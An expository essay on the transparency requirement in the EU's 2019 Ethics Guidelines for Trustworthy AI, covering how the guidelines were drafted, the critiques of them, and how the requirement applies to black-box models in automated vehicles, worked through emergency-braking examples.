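# The transparency requirement in the EU ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and its use in critical sectors

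## The guidelines and the terms they use

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* are voluntary recommendations for organisations that develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence (AI) in the European Union. An independent group of 52 experts wrote them at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and presented them on 8 April 2019. They set out seven requirements that an AI system should meet to deserve people's trust. The fourth, transparency, roughly means that someone can find out afterwards how a system reached a decision, that the people affected can get an explanation they understand, and that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do. EU legislators later referred to the guidelines in the AI Act, which is legally binding.

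### Who wrote them

In April 2018 the Commission published an AI strategy that called, among other things, for a suitable ethical and legal framework. To help supply it, the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) that June. Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group from within the Commission, described its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group had to write ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI, and to advise governments and EU institutions on policy and investment. Its members came from universities, companies, consumer organisations and trade unions. They had six months from their first meeting to produce a draft and three more to revise it, and people both inside and outside the group complained about the timetable.

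The draft appeared on 18 December 2018 and was open to public consultation for six weeks. It drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The experts met nine times in person before they adopted the final text by consensus in March 2019. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but Smuha reports that nobody did. The consensus covered the document as a whole; according to a statement on its first page, not every member necessarily agrees with every sentence.

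Some of the signatories were still unhappy. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 26 representatives of companies and industry associations among the 52 members, and four specialists in ethics. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of the 52, told them that he and a colleague had drawn up a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, and that industry members had pressed for the term to be removed. The list included AI systems that operate in disguise, an item directly related to transparency. The final guidelines mention covert AI systems among examples of "critical concerns" that need careful thought, but do not prohibit them.

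This account may be one-sided, because it comes from participants who lost the argument, and the head of Digitaleurope, the industry association at the centre of the complaint, declined to comment. But a second member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told much the same story. Smuha writes that opinion on the most controversial points often did not divide by interest group. Her examples are the possible long-term risk of machines with general intelligence and a proposed principle of doing good. Klöver and Fanta support her on the first, since they report that the members who threatened to leave over it were an ethicist and a philosopher. Her remark does not settle whether opinion on the red lines divided by interest group. In *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, a commentary excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger called the result "a compromise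 of which I am not proud" but also the best text on the subject in the world.

### Whose guidelines they are

According to the notice at the front of the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the group is solely responsible for the contents, which do not state an official position of the Commission. The final version carries the same disclaimer. People often call the document "the Commission's guidelines", including Klöver and Fanta, and Metzinger in his commentary, although he helped to write the guidelines. The mistake is easy to make because the Commission created the group, chose its members, lent it staff and publishes the text on its website.

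The Commission adopted a separate, shorter paper, the communication *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on 8 April 2019, the day the guidelines came out. In it, the Commission welcomed the experts' work as "valuable input for its policy-making", supported the seven requirements, which it restated in its own words, and encouraged organisations to apply them. It also described the guidelines as non-binding and noted that they create no new legal obligations. The seven requirements therefore have the Commission's political backing, but the text that explains them remains the work of the expert group. A company that ignores the guidelines does not break the law merely by ignoring them, but it may well break existing laws that overlap with the guidelines, such as those on data protection or product safety.

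Metzinger and Pachl both thought voluntary rules were far too weak. Smuha answers that the group's mandate was to write non-binding guidelines and that no expert group of this kind can make law. This is a fair defence of the experts, though not of the mandate. The experts themselves did not think voluntary guidance was enough. In their second document, delivered in June 2019 and containing 33 policy and investment recommendations by the European Commission's count, they urged the EU to consider requiring traceability, as well as audits and checks before deployment, for AI systems that can significantly affect human lives.

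### How the text is built

The guidelines move from the abstract to the concrete, starting with the concept of trustworthy AI, which has three components. Trustworthy AI is lawful, meaning that it complies with applicable laws, and ethical, meaning that it respects ethical principles and values. It is also robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a system can do harm even when everyone responsible for it has good intentions.

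The AI HLEG's draft had only two components, one of which combined law and ethics. Many commenters objected that this blurred the difference between legal and moral duties. Some suspected "ethics washing", the practice of professing ethical principles to avoid binding rules. A small legal task force within the group then separated law from ethics throughout the draft. The separation matters for transparency because an organisation can disclose everything the law requires and still fall short of the guidelines, and it cannot use compliance with the guidelines to excuse breaking the law.

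Below the components, the guidelines set out four ethical principles, which the group drew from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The draft had a fifth, beneficence, or doing good. Explicability means that organisations should keep their processes transparent, communicate openly what their AI systems can do, and explain the systems' decisions as far as possible.

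From the four principles the group derived its seven requirements, down from ten in the draft. Smuha lists what each one includes:

| Requirement | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 1. Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights; people's ability to decide for themselves; human supervision of the system |
| 2. Technical robustness and safety | Security against attack; a fallback plan; accuracy; reliable and reproducible results |
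| 3. Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; sound data; control over who has access to it |
| 4. Transparency | Traceability; explainability; communication |
| 5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias; accessibility; involving those affected |
| 6. Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability; effects on society and democracy |
| 7. Accountability | Auditability; reporting and reducing harm; handling trade-offs; redress |

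In the guidelines, explicability is a principle, transparency is the requirement that puts it into practice, and explainability is one part of that requirement.

The requirements can conflict. The draft already contained a warning that transparency "can open the door to misuse", and commenters asked what to do in such cases. The group responded with a section on trade-offs, under which the development and use of a system should not go ahead in a given form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

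The last and most practical layer is an assessment list, a series of questions an organisation can use to check its own system against each requirement. The experts had wanted to test the list on a few real uses before publishing it, but the deadline made that impossible, so they proposed a public trial instead. The trial ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and organisations could respond through a survey, interviews or an online forum. The European Commission dates the revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), to July 2020. ALTAI is also a checklist, for developers and deployers to assess their own systems.

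### General rules and critical sectors

The guidelines are meant for every AI system in every industry, and the group knew that this was a weakness. Its draft contrasts a system that recommends songs with one that recommends a critical medical treatment. The European Commission made the same point by comparing a system that recommends an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses cancer, and concluded that supervision could be lighter where less is at stake. In the final guidelines, the group wrote that the need for an additional sector-by-sector approach should be explored. In *Europe's technology industries call for stronger sectoral approach in future EU guidelines*, Orgalim, which represents those industries, agreed. It called the guidelines a positive first step but wanted differences between sectors to get more attention in the trial of the assessment list.

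Neither the group nor the Commission worked out what transparency should involve in each sector. The guidelines refer to "critical" and "safety-critical" applications, mostly in connection with audits. In the sections that follow, a "critical sector" is one in which an error can kill or injure someone or cut off an essential service. Road transport, aviation and medicine all qualify. The technique a system uses does not determine whether its use is critical, since much the same software can sort holiday photographs or look for pedestrians in front of a car.

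### Models, training and black boxes

Transparency is difficult largely because of one family of techniques, machine learning. In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules the computer follows, but for some tasks nobody knows how to write them. The AI HLEG's *A definition of AI* (2018), which accompanied the draft guidelines, gives the example of a robot that must decide from a picture whether a floor needs cleaning. A person sees the dirt at once, but the computer receives a long string of numbers, and no one can readily say which patterns in them amount to dirt.

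Machine learning avoids the problem by using examples. Engineers collect many pictures of floors and label each one clean or dirty. They then choose a model, which is a mathematical procedure with many adjustable numbers that turns an input (the picture) into an output (the verdict). During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on the labelled pictures, compares its verdicts with the correct labels and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The engineers then test the model on pictures not used in training, and the share it gets right is its accuracy. The AI HLEG stressed that some percentage of error, usually a small one, always remains. This error hardly matters for a cleaning robot, but in a critical sector it is the reason for wanting to know how the model reaches its decisions.

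A neural network is a model made of many small processing units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, applies a simple further calculation and passes the outcome on. In deep learning, the most successful version, several layers of units lie between the input and the output, and each layer works on what the previous one produced. Training sets the weights, so no engineer decides what an individual weight should be or stand for.

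This is how a black box comes about. The AI HLEG used the term for cases in which a decision cannot be traced back to the reason for it. A system can be a black box even to its owner, who can print out every weight, repeat every multiplication by hand and know exactly what the network computed, yet still be unable to say why that floor counted as dirty. A trade secret is a different obstacle, because the company may understand its system but decline to explain it. Disclosure removes that obstacle but does little to make a black box understandable. Some products of machine learning are not black boxes. A short decision tree, for example, is a series of yes-or-no questions that a computer has learned from data, and anyone can read it from top to bottom.

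### Other guidelines of the period

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, including the AI HLEG's. Most were published after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, more than any other principle, and no principle appeared in all of them.

The figure of 73 is good evidence that by 2019 almost everyone who wrote such guidelines wanted something called transparency, but it does little to show that they wanted the same thing. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under transparency if it used any of a family of terms that included explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure. They found that the 73 documents differed widely on what organisations should disclose. Some called for the source code, others for the uses made of data, the limitations of the system or the name of whoever is responsible for it.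 Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while proposals for technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. The sample also leans heavily towards rich countries, with no document from an individual African or South American state.

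## What the transparency requirement asks for

The guidelines deal with transparency in three places: a paragraph on the principle of explicability, a short section on the fourth requirement, and a set of questions in the assessment list. The two clauses that matter most for black boxes in critical sectors are in the paragraph on explicability, not in the section on the fourth requirement.

### The principle of explicability

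Under this principle, an organisation should explain its system's decisions, as far as possible, to everyone they affect, directly or indirectly. The experts wanted this openness partly because it helps users trust AI, but mainly because people cannot properly contest a decision without such information. For example, a loan applicant who learns that the bank's software counted a debt she has already repaid can point out the mistake and ask for a new decision. She could not do this if the bank told her only that her score was too low.

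This reason fits decisions that an institution makes about a person and can later reverse. It fits a car's braking decisions less well, because the car has either stopped in time or hit the pedestrian before anyone can object. After a collision, people can still dispute who was to blame and who should pay, and engineers still need to know what went wrong to prevent another.

### Traceability, explainability and communication

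Traceability mostly means keeping records. An organisation should document its data sets, how it gathered and labelled them, the algorithms it used and the decisions the system makes. These records help people find out why a decision was wrong and avoid repeating the mistake. The guidelines call for documentation "to the best possible standard" but do not name a standard or specify which records to keep or for how long.

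Explainability covers both the technology and the human decisions around it. People should be able to understand and trace the system's decisions. The organisation should also be able to explain why it uses the system, why it designed the system as it did, and how far the system's output shapes its own decisions. These human decisions are much easier to explain, since a manufacturer can say why it put a neural network in a car even if the network's decisions are hard to trace.

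Whenever a system significantly affects people's lives, it should be possible to demand a suitable explanation of how it reaches decisions. The explanation should be timely and adapted to the expertise of the recipient, for example a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. The experts also warned that making a system more explainable may make it less accurate, and vice versa.

The part of the requirement on communication states that an AI system should not pass for a human. People have a right to know that they are interacting with an AI system, and they should be able to choose a human instead where their fundamental rights require it. The organisation should also tell end users, and the professionals who work with the system, about its capabilities and limitations, which could include its level of accuracy. This part does not mention bystanders, although a pedestrian has as much at stake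 in a car's limitations as the driver does.

### Black boxes and proportionality

The experts conceded that an explanation of why a model produced a particular output "is not always possible". For such black boxes, they wrote that other measures may be required, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about the system's capabilities, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights.

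A black box is therefore acceptable in principle, but the substitutes for an explanation do not reveal why the system produced a particular output. An investigator can learn from good records what the system did, and from an audit how its makers built it and how well it performs. An honest description of its capabilities gives users a rough idea of what to expect.

Under the proportionality clause, the degree of explicability needed depends on the context and on how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be. In the guidelines' examples, inaccurate shopping recommendations raise little ethical concern, unlike a system that evaluates whether to release a convicted offender on parole. These examples are so far apart that they give little help with cases in between, and the guidelines provide no scale on which to place a new case.

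The two clauses conflict in critical sectors. Where a wrong output can kill, the proportionality clause calls for the most explanation, but the black-box clause excuses the organisation from giving an explanation it does not have. The guidelines contain no rule about which clause prevails. On a permissive reading, good records, audits and honest communication are enough however severe the consequences. On a strict reading, they are not enough above some level of severity. The wording slightly favours the permissive reading, because the only condition in the black-box clause concerns fundamental rights, not severity. However, the right to life is a fundamental right, so the condition may still make severity relevant.

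### Audits and trade-offs

Some related duties come under the seventh requirement, accountability. Under the guidelines, independent auditors should be able to examine AI systems that affect fundamental rights, including those in safety-critical applications. An audit covers the algorithms, the data and the design process. It does not oblige a company to publish its business model or intellectual property, so a manufacturer can satisfy this clause by opening its software to an auditor while keeping it secret from the public. The clause does not require anyone to carry out an independent audit, only that one be possible.

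When two requirements conflict, as explainability and accuracy can, the organisation should identify the interests at stake, weigh the risks to ethical principles, and document the reasons for its choice. Whoever makes the choice is accountable for it and should keep it under review. Smuha stresses that some rights and principles, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be balanced against others. Under the guidelines, a system should not go ahead without an acceptable trade-off. This rule is the nearest the guidelines come to prohibiting a black box, but the organisation itself judges whether its trade-off is acceptable.

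### The assessment lists of 2019 and 2020

In its 2019 pilot list, the group turned the transparency requirement into questions. Those on traceability cover whether the organisation has documented how it built and tested the system and what the outcomes were. For a system that learns from data, this includes how the developers trained it and which data they selected, and for one with hand-written rules, it includes the test scenarios. The outcomes include those the system would have reached in other cases, such as for other groups of users.

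Under explainability, the organisation has to assess how far people can understand the system's decisions, how much they influence the organisation's own decisions, why it deployed this system in this area, and how the system creates value for it. It also has to assess whether it has ensured an explanation that all users can understand. A company using a black-box system would have to answer no, although the principle of explicability allows for such systems. The list does not specify what should follow from that answer.

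The remaining questions on explainability concern design. They cover whether the developers had interpretability in mind from the start, whether they researched and tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible for the application, whether they can analyse and update their training and testing data, and whether they can examine the model's workings after training. The question about the simplest model is the most demanding, because it applies before a company has committed to a black-box model. A company can hardly claim that an explanation is impossible if a short decision tree would have been adequate. The word "possible" is hard to interpret, however, since the list does not specify how much accuracy a company should give up for a simpler model.

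The questions on communication cover more than the text of the requirement. The group asked whether users know that they are dealing with an AI system and understand its limitations. It also asked whether the organisation had considered third parties and the general public, and whether it had allowed for human failings such as confusion and fatigue.

More than 350 stakeholders took part in the trial of this list, according to the European Commission's page *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. The final version, ALTAI, focuses more on the system in operation. Its questions on traceability include whether the organisation logs the system's decisions, can trace which data and model led to a particular decision, and continuously checks the quality of inputs and outputs. These measures would help anyone investigating an accident.

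The questions on explainability were cut heavily, leaving two: whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it continuously surveys users to find out if they understand those decisions. Such a survey measures whether users find an explanation clear, not whether it is correct. The black-box and proportionality clauses moved into the introduction to these questions. The question about the simplest and most interpretable model was removed, and it had been the only direct check on whether a company needed a black box at all.

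Like the pilot list, ALTAI is not binding. As Inside Global Tech noted in *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020), it came without a certification scheme, and organisations may add or ignore elements as they see fit. A company can therefore leave out questions whose answers it dislikes.

### An emergency brake, clause by clause

Suppose a manufacturer sells a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera sends pictures to a neural network, which gives each object ahead a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a pedestrian. An ordinary program calculates the time left before a collision by dividing the distance to the object by the speed at which the car is approaching it. If the score is above 0.8 and less than one second remains, the program applies the brakes. The driver is responsible for driving throughout.

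One evening the network gives a pedestrian carrying a large umbrella a score of 0.4, and the car does not brake. How fully can the manufacturer comply with each clause?

| Clause | What it involves here | Can the manufacturer comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Document data and training | Keeping the pictures, labels and training methods | Yes |
| Document the system's decisions | Storing pictures, scores and brake commands | In part: a near miss that the network overlooked may leave no record |
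| Find out why a decision was wrong | Tracing the failure to the score of 0.4, then explaining the score | In part: the first step only |
| Explain the technical process | Explaining the braking program and the network | In part: the program only |
| Explain the human decisions | Giving reasons for fitting the system and for choosing 0.8 | Yes |
| Explain in time | Answering the driver, the victim or an investigator | Undefined: no time limit |
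| Suit the explanation to its audience | Writing for laypeople, regulators and researchers | In part: no version can include a reason the manufacturer lacks |
| Tell people that they are interacting with AI | A notice in the car or the manual | Yes for drivers; undefined for pedestrians |
| Offer a human alternative where rights require it | Perhaps a switch that turns the system off | Undefined |
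| Communicate capabilities and limits | Warning about darkness, rain or unusual shapes | In part: known limits only |
| Use substitutes for a black box | Records, audits and open communication | Undefined: no measure of how much is enough |
| Match explicability to severity | Treating a possible death as very severe | Undefined: no scale |
| Allow independent audits | Giving an auditor access to software and data | Yes, though the guidelines set no pass mark |
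| Document trade-offs | Recording why the manufacturer preferred one design to another | Yes |
| Stop if no trade-off is acceptable | Withdrawing or redesigning the system | Undefined: no test of acceptability |
| Try the simplest model (pilot list only) | Comparing the network with simpler detectors | In part: the tolerable loss of accuracy is undefined |

The manufacturer can comply most fully where the clause concerns human choices, such as the choice of 0.8. If the engineers had chosen 0.3, the car would have braked for the pedestrian with the umbrella, but it would also brake more often for shadows and road signs, and a car that stops hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Somebody weighed missed pedestrians against needless stops, and the guidelines give good grounds for asking who did so, on what evidence, and where they recorded it. A regulator could learn a good deal about the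 car's safety from the answers, even if the network stayed a black box.

Communicating a system's limits is difficult because the manufacturer may not know them. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026), a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, mentions a case in which Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. He observes that developers generally find such mistakes only through extensive testing, because they do not understand the system well enough to foresee them.

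The clause on stopping is the hardest to apply. The lack of an explanation alone cannot justify withdrawing a system that can fail to brake for a person, though a strict regulator might argue that it does. If the system prevents more deaths than it causes, withdrawing it would lead to more deaths, and prevention of harm is one of the guidelines' four principles. A decision to withdraw it also needs evidence about how the car performs with and without the system, and the transparency requirement does not include such a comparison.

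### Metzinger's criticism and the replies

Metzinger's complaint about the deleted red lines was part of a wider attack on the guidelines. In extracts from his commentary published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he calls them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and says they gloss over explainability with rhetoric. He also dismisses the idea of trustworthy AI as conceptual nonsense, arguing that only people can be trustworthy. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation*, he finds "no real normative substance" in the guidelines as far as concrete recommendations go. His charge of ethics washing is that industry keeps ethical debates going to buy time before binding laws arrive. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages left out of the final guidelines, agreed in *The European Commission's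 Ethics*.

Metzinger is largely right that the transparency requirement is vague, as the number of undefined entries in the table suggests. Klöver and Fanta, who are otherwise sympathetic to him, found the guidelines as a whole "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes, but they too thought it unclear how organisations were to explain decisions while researchers were still looking for a way to do it. The vagueness may not have been deliberate. A text that had to cover every industry, be agreed by 52 people in nine months and deal with an unsolved technical problem would probably have been vague even if every member had wanted it to be precise.

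Smuha answers several of these objections without naming Metzinger. She points out that the final text applies the term "trustworthy" to the people and organisations around a system as well as to the machine, which addresses the complaint that only people can be trustworthy. On enforcement, she notes that many binding EU rules already applied to AI, that the Commission was speeding up its reviews of some of them, and that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. She also cites incoming Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's promise to propose legislation within her first 100 days.

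The Commission published a white paper for consultation on 19 February 2020. Two ethicists from the expert group complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The proposal for the AI Act followed in April 2021, so the ethics debate did not prevent legislation, although it may have delayed it. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, which suited the companies that wanted no new rules. The interruption probably caused little delay, since the group still delivered its policy recommendations on time.

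### Robbins's argument against the principle

Metzinger wanted a firmer text, but Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks that a principle requiring AI to be explicable is a mistake, however firm its wording. He cites the group's draft as one of many documents that contain such a principle.

His first objection is that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who makes it. He demands a reason from his daughter when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts to dance. Requiring children always to be able to explain themselves would be absurd, and he thinks requiring AI to be explicable is the same kind of error. It would also rule out harmless and useful systems. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected cardiac arrests 30 seconds faster on average than human operators and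 was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the operators. He argues that if it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it.

The proportionality clause in the final guidelines meets much of this objection, because it ties the need for explanation to the consequences of an error. Robbins expected this sort of reply, and says that once we specify in a principle which decisions need explaining, the principle no longer has anything to do with AI. He may be right, but this is a weak objection to the guidelines, because a general duty to explain harmful decisions can still deserve special mention where a new technology makes it hard to fulfil.

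His cardiac-arrest example is also less safe than he suggests, since an operator who relies on the software may listen less carefully. The emergency brake fails his test because a needless stop can cause a collision that a car without the system would have avoided, even if a pedestrian the system fails to detect may be no worse off than without it.

Robbins also makes a more ambitious argument, which is the "catch" in his title. If a decision needs an explanation, somebody must be able to check that the considerations behind it were acceptable, so that person must already know which considerations are acceptable. But anyone who knows this, Robbins argues, could write those considerations into an ordinary program, which would make machine learning unnecessary. He concludes that machine learning should not be used to make any decision that requires an explanation.

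Robbins's argument is weakest in its step from knowing the acceptable considerations to writing the program. Everybody knows that a person in the road is a good reason to brake and that a shadow is a bad one, but no programmer can write rules that reliably tell the two apart in a camera image. An explanation showing that the network had reacted to a shadow would still be valuable. The argument works better for loans, where the acceptable considerations, such as income and debt, are already figures on a form. Even there, a bank may know which figures should count but not how much weight to give each.

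Other philosophers reject an explainability requirement because they think accuracy is what matters. Buijsman replies that people often work alongside AI systems, and an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent of the time with advice from a system that was 86 per cent accurate, because they mostly kept their first answer when the advice differed. Dell'Acqua (2022) found the opposite problem in a study of 181 professional recruiters. Those with a highly accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a less accurate one.

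These results undermine the claim that accuracy is enough, but they do not show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman concedes that current explanations of AI systems typically fall short of what such users need. He proposes that the final decision must be explainable, even if the AI system is not. Under this proposal, a human may use an opaque system for support if they can justify the decision without referring to the system's output. This cannot work for emergency braking, because the driver has no time to review the network's score in the last second before a collision. The decisions that humans can explain are the ones they made beforehand, when they chose the network, set the threshold and put the car on sale.

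## How the requirement was applied to automated vehicles

Two attempts to adapt the general guidance to road vehicles followed within three years. In 2020 a panel appointed by the Commission published recommendations on the ethics of automated vehicles. In 2021 two researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, applied the whole assessment list to cars. Neither text is binding or states an official Commission position. Later research projects tried to build tools from this work, and a study at a truck manufacturer examined whether engineers could write explainability into a specification.

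### The 2020 recommendations

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), the report of a 14-member panel, made 20 recommendations on road safety, data and algorithms, and responsibility. It divided the work among manufacturers and deployers, policymakers, and researchers, whereas the guidelines had mostly addressed organisations in general.

Recommendation 14 is to make algorithmic decisions less opaque. Manufacturers should develop user-centred methods and interfaces that explain how a vehicle reaches its decisions. They should also use plain language, be open about the vehicle's capabilities and purpose, and make outcomes traceable, so that people can get factual, intelligible explanations, particularly when something has gone wrong for them. Policymakers should support research on explainable AI, and researchers should develop the techniques and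 ways to document data and algorithms for readers with different expertise.

Most of this restates the guidelines, but the panel also named a type of explanation, the counterfactual, which states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. The panel called such explanations "a safe and easy way" to investigate why a vehicle stopped or swerved, and wanted them to cover why the software recognised, or failed to recognise, an object as a dog, a bike or a pedestrian. For the pedestrian with the umbrella, one might be that the network would have given a score above 0.8 if the umbrella had been closed. The manufacturer could find this out by running the network again on an altered picture, without understanding the network's weights. "Easy" is still too strong, because engineers can alter a picture in countless ways, many of which may raise the score, and somebody has to decide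 which of them to report.

Much of the panel's reasoning on this point concerns discrimination rather than collisions. One of its examples is a mobility service that responds differently to comparable ride requests. Like the loan applicant, a passenger refused a ride can use an explanation to challenge the decision.

Recommendation 15 concerns literacy in data, algorithms and AI. Under it, people should know enough to exercise their rights, including privacy and the right to question, negotiate or refuse the use of an automated vehicle. Policymakers should give public and educational institutions explicit duties to teach people of all ages. Manufacturers should inform people clearly and proactively, and support training and public debate. Researchers should find out what users struggle with and which information, skills and interfaces would help. The panel reasoned that many people will find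 even the most careful explanations hard to follow, and that people have unequal opportunities to learn what they need. This reasoning is realistic, but education does little for a pedestrian who has two seconds to decide whether to cross. A manufacturer might also be tempted to blame people for not understanding a poor explanation, although the panel did not offer literacy as a substitute for Recommendation 14.

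Recommendation 18 is on accountability, which the panel defined as the obligation to explain something that has happened and one's own role in it. Under this recommendation, the relevant people must be able to explain a vehicle's action by reference to the choices of at least one person involved in design, control or use, but they need not trace every action to an individual human act. For the emergency brake, the choice of the 0.8 threshold might be enough, even if no one could explain the score of 0.4. But the panel added that accountability can be fair only if the wider system of people and technology to which the vehicles belong is not "too complex, opaque, or unpredictable". The guidelines allow a black box if records, audits and open communication compensate for it, whereas the panel wanted a limit on opacity itself, though it did not specify that limit.

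Vellinga (2026), in *Trustworthy AI on the Road*, matched the transparency requirement with five of the 20 recommendations: reducing opacity, the duty to explain, telling people about data collection, auditing algorithms, and opening up valuable data sets. She counted literacy under privacy and data governance instead. Her main concern was that vehicle law, as it stood in April 2024, did little to make any of this compulsory.

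### The Joint Research Centre's criteria

Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, believed they were the first to translate all seven requirements to automated vehicles. They condensed ALTAI, the 2020 assessment list, into 70 criteria. Five of these concern transparency: taking measures for traceability, explaining decisions to users, surveying users on whether they understand those decisions, telling users they are dealing with AI, and informing them about the system's purpose, criteria and limitations.

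The two researchers set out to judge the maturity, relevance and time horizon of each criterion. They combined relevance and time horizon on one three-level scale: critical in the short term, important in the medium term, and having an impact in the long term. The scale therefore cannot show that a criterion is vital but not urgent, or urgent but minor. They assigned the levels themselves and called the result a qualitative interpretation of their own analysis. They discussed maturity in the text, without a scale, based on the research available in 2021. The written assessments are therefore better evidence than the ratings, and those on transparency mostly describe a field at an early stage.

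Traceability had the longest history. Safety standards for cars already require manufacturers to link each requirement to the design, code and tests that fulfil it. This was already hard for conventional cars, whose electronic control units can involve around 100,000 such items. The two researchers cited an estimate of up to 10 million for an automated vehicle. A trained network makes the task harder still, because nobody can link a requirement such as "recognise pedestrians" to particular weights the way they can link it to lines of ordinary code. The researchers called fitting trained models and data sets into this system an immature research question. They also wanted new ways to select what to record, since the vehicle's sensors produce too much data to keep.

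They found that explaining decisions requires both new models and new interfaces. They did not propose a way to survey users' understanding. The closest they came was to ask how certain the system can be that a user has understood an explanation, which differs from surveying users because the system could be certain and still be wrong.

Fernández Llorca and Gómez judged that research on communicating risk was well established, but that manufacturers needed new ways to inform people early in their use of a vehicle, so that they would neither rely on it too much nor refuse to use it. They thought people outside should be able to recognise an automated vehicle. However, like the guidelines, they left bystanders out when it came to explaining benefits and risks, and would inform only those inside, because other road users are not users of the vehicle.

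### Five layers of an automated vehicle

Fernández Llorca and Gómez assessed the vehicle as a whole for most purposes, because assessing each of its AI systems separately seemed less feasible. For explainability, they divided it into five layers, each of which may contain several AI systems.

Localisation locates the vehicle to within a few centimetres. Satellite positioning gives a rough location, and the software then compares what the sensors detect with a detailed map. Scene understanding finds moving objects around the vehicle, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and predicts where they will go. Path planning uses both results, along with the traffic rules and the chosen route, to calculate a path and speed for the next stretch of road. Control turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking, and corrects any difference between the planned and actual movement. User interaction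 is the exchange of information with people inside and outside the vehicle.

The two researchers listed several barriers and questions for each layer, of which these are examples:

| Layer | Barrier to explanation | Question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | The map may differ from the real road | How close is the vehicle to the edge of the mapped area? |
| Scene understanding | The training data contain too few examples of some situations | How certain is the system about what the objects around it are doing and will do? |
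| Path planning | The plan depends on the results of other systems | Why did the vehicle choose this manoeuvre? |
| Control | Several actions and outcomes may be possible | Can the vehicle physically follow the planned path? |
| User interaction | Different people need different things | How confident can users be that the system has understood their commands? |

The division helps to locate a fault. If a vehicle brakes for something that is not there, the planning software may have worked correctly on false input from scene understanding. An explanation of the plan alone would then be accurate but leave out the cause.

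Only one of the 18 questions on the full list begins with "why", and it concerns the choice of manoeuvre. The others are mostly about accuracy, certainty, limits and what the vehicle will do next. Engineers can answer many of these by testing the system, even if they cannot explain any single output. This makes the list more practical than only asking for reasons, but it also extends explainability to questions about accuracy, such as whether a system detects pedestrians properly. The guidelines put accuracy under technical robustness and safety.

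Of the five layers, Fernández Llorca and Gómez found the most research on scene understanding, including a method that highlights the parts of a camera image that matter for steering. They found that robotics researchers had developed ways to explain plans, but nobody had yet applied the methods covered in their review to automated driving, and there was little research on explainable control. Fernández Llorca and Gómez also noted the spread of end-to-end methods, in which a single trained model goes from sensor data to a driving decision. Each layer such a model replaces leaves engineers with fewer intermediate results for locating a fault.

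### Three audiences for a sudden stop

Fernández Llorca and Gómez distinguished three audiences for explanations: road users inside and outside the vehicle; the developers and researchers who build the technology; and the authorities that approve vehicles, together with accident investigators and insurers. In one of their examples, passengers may want an explanation for a sudden stop.

Suppose the wind blows a plastic sheet across a city street in front of a driverless shuttle. The network gives the sheet a score of 0.85 for being a pedestrian. The threshold is again 0.8, so the planning software triggers an emergency stop. A standing passenger falls and hurts her wrist, and a van stops just short of the shuttle.

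In the first few seconds after the shuttle stops, the passenger needs to know whether she is in danger, whether it is about to move again and, roughly, what happened. A message that it had stopped for a pedestrian would accurately report the software's result, but there was no pedestrian. If she can see the plastic sheet, she will probably trust the next message less. Saying that the shuttle had stopped for an obstacle would avoid the false statement but hide the software's mistake.

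For the van driver and a cyclist waiting to pass, knowing what the shuttle will do next matters more than an explanation of what it just did. The driver needs to know at once that the shuttle is braking. Brake lights show him that, and knowing the reason would not help him stop any sooner. The cyclist needs to know whether the shuttle will stay where it is.

When an automated car brakes for a plastic sheet it has mistaken for a pedestrian, its developers need the image, the score, the predicted movement of the supposed pedestrian, the plan and the software version to establish that the car braked as planned and that the error arose in scene understanding. They must then check whether the network also misclassifies other plastic sheets as people, and whether a correction would make it miss real pedestrians. Fernández Llorca and Gómez argued that explanations can improve performance by exposing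 a model's weaknesses. Elsewhere they repeated the guidelines' warning that greater explainability may reduce accuracy. The two positions are compatible, because engineers can study a model's errors without replacing it with a simpler one.

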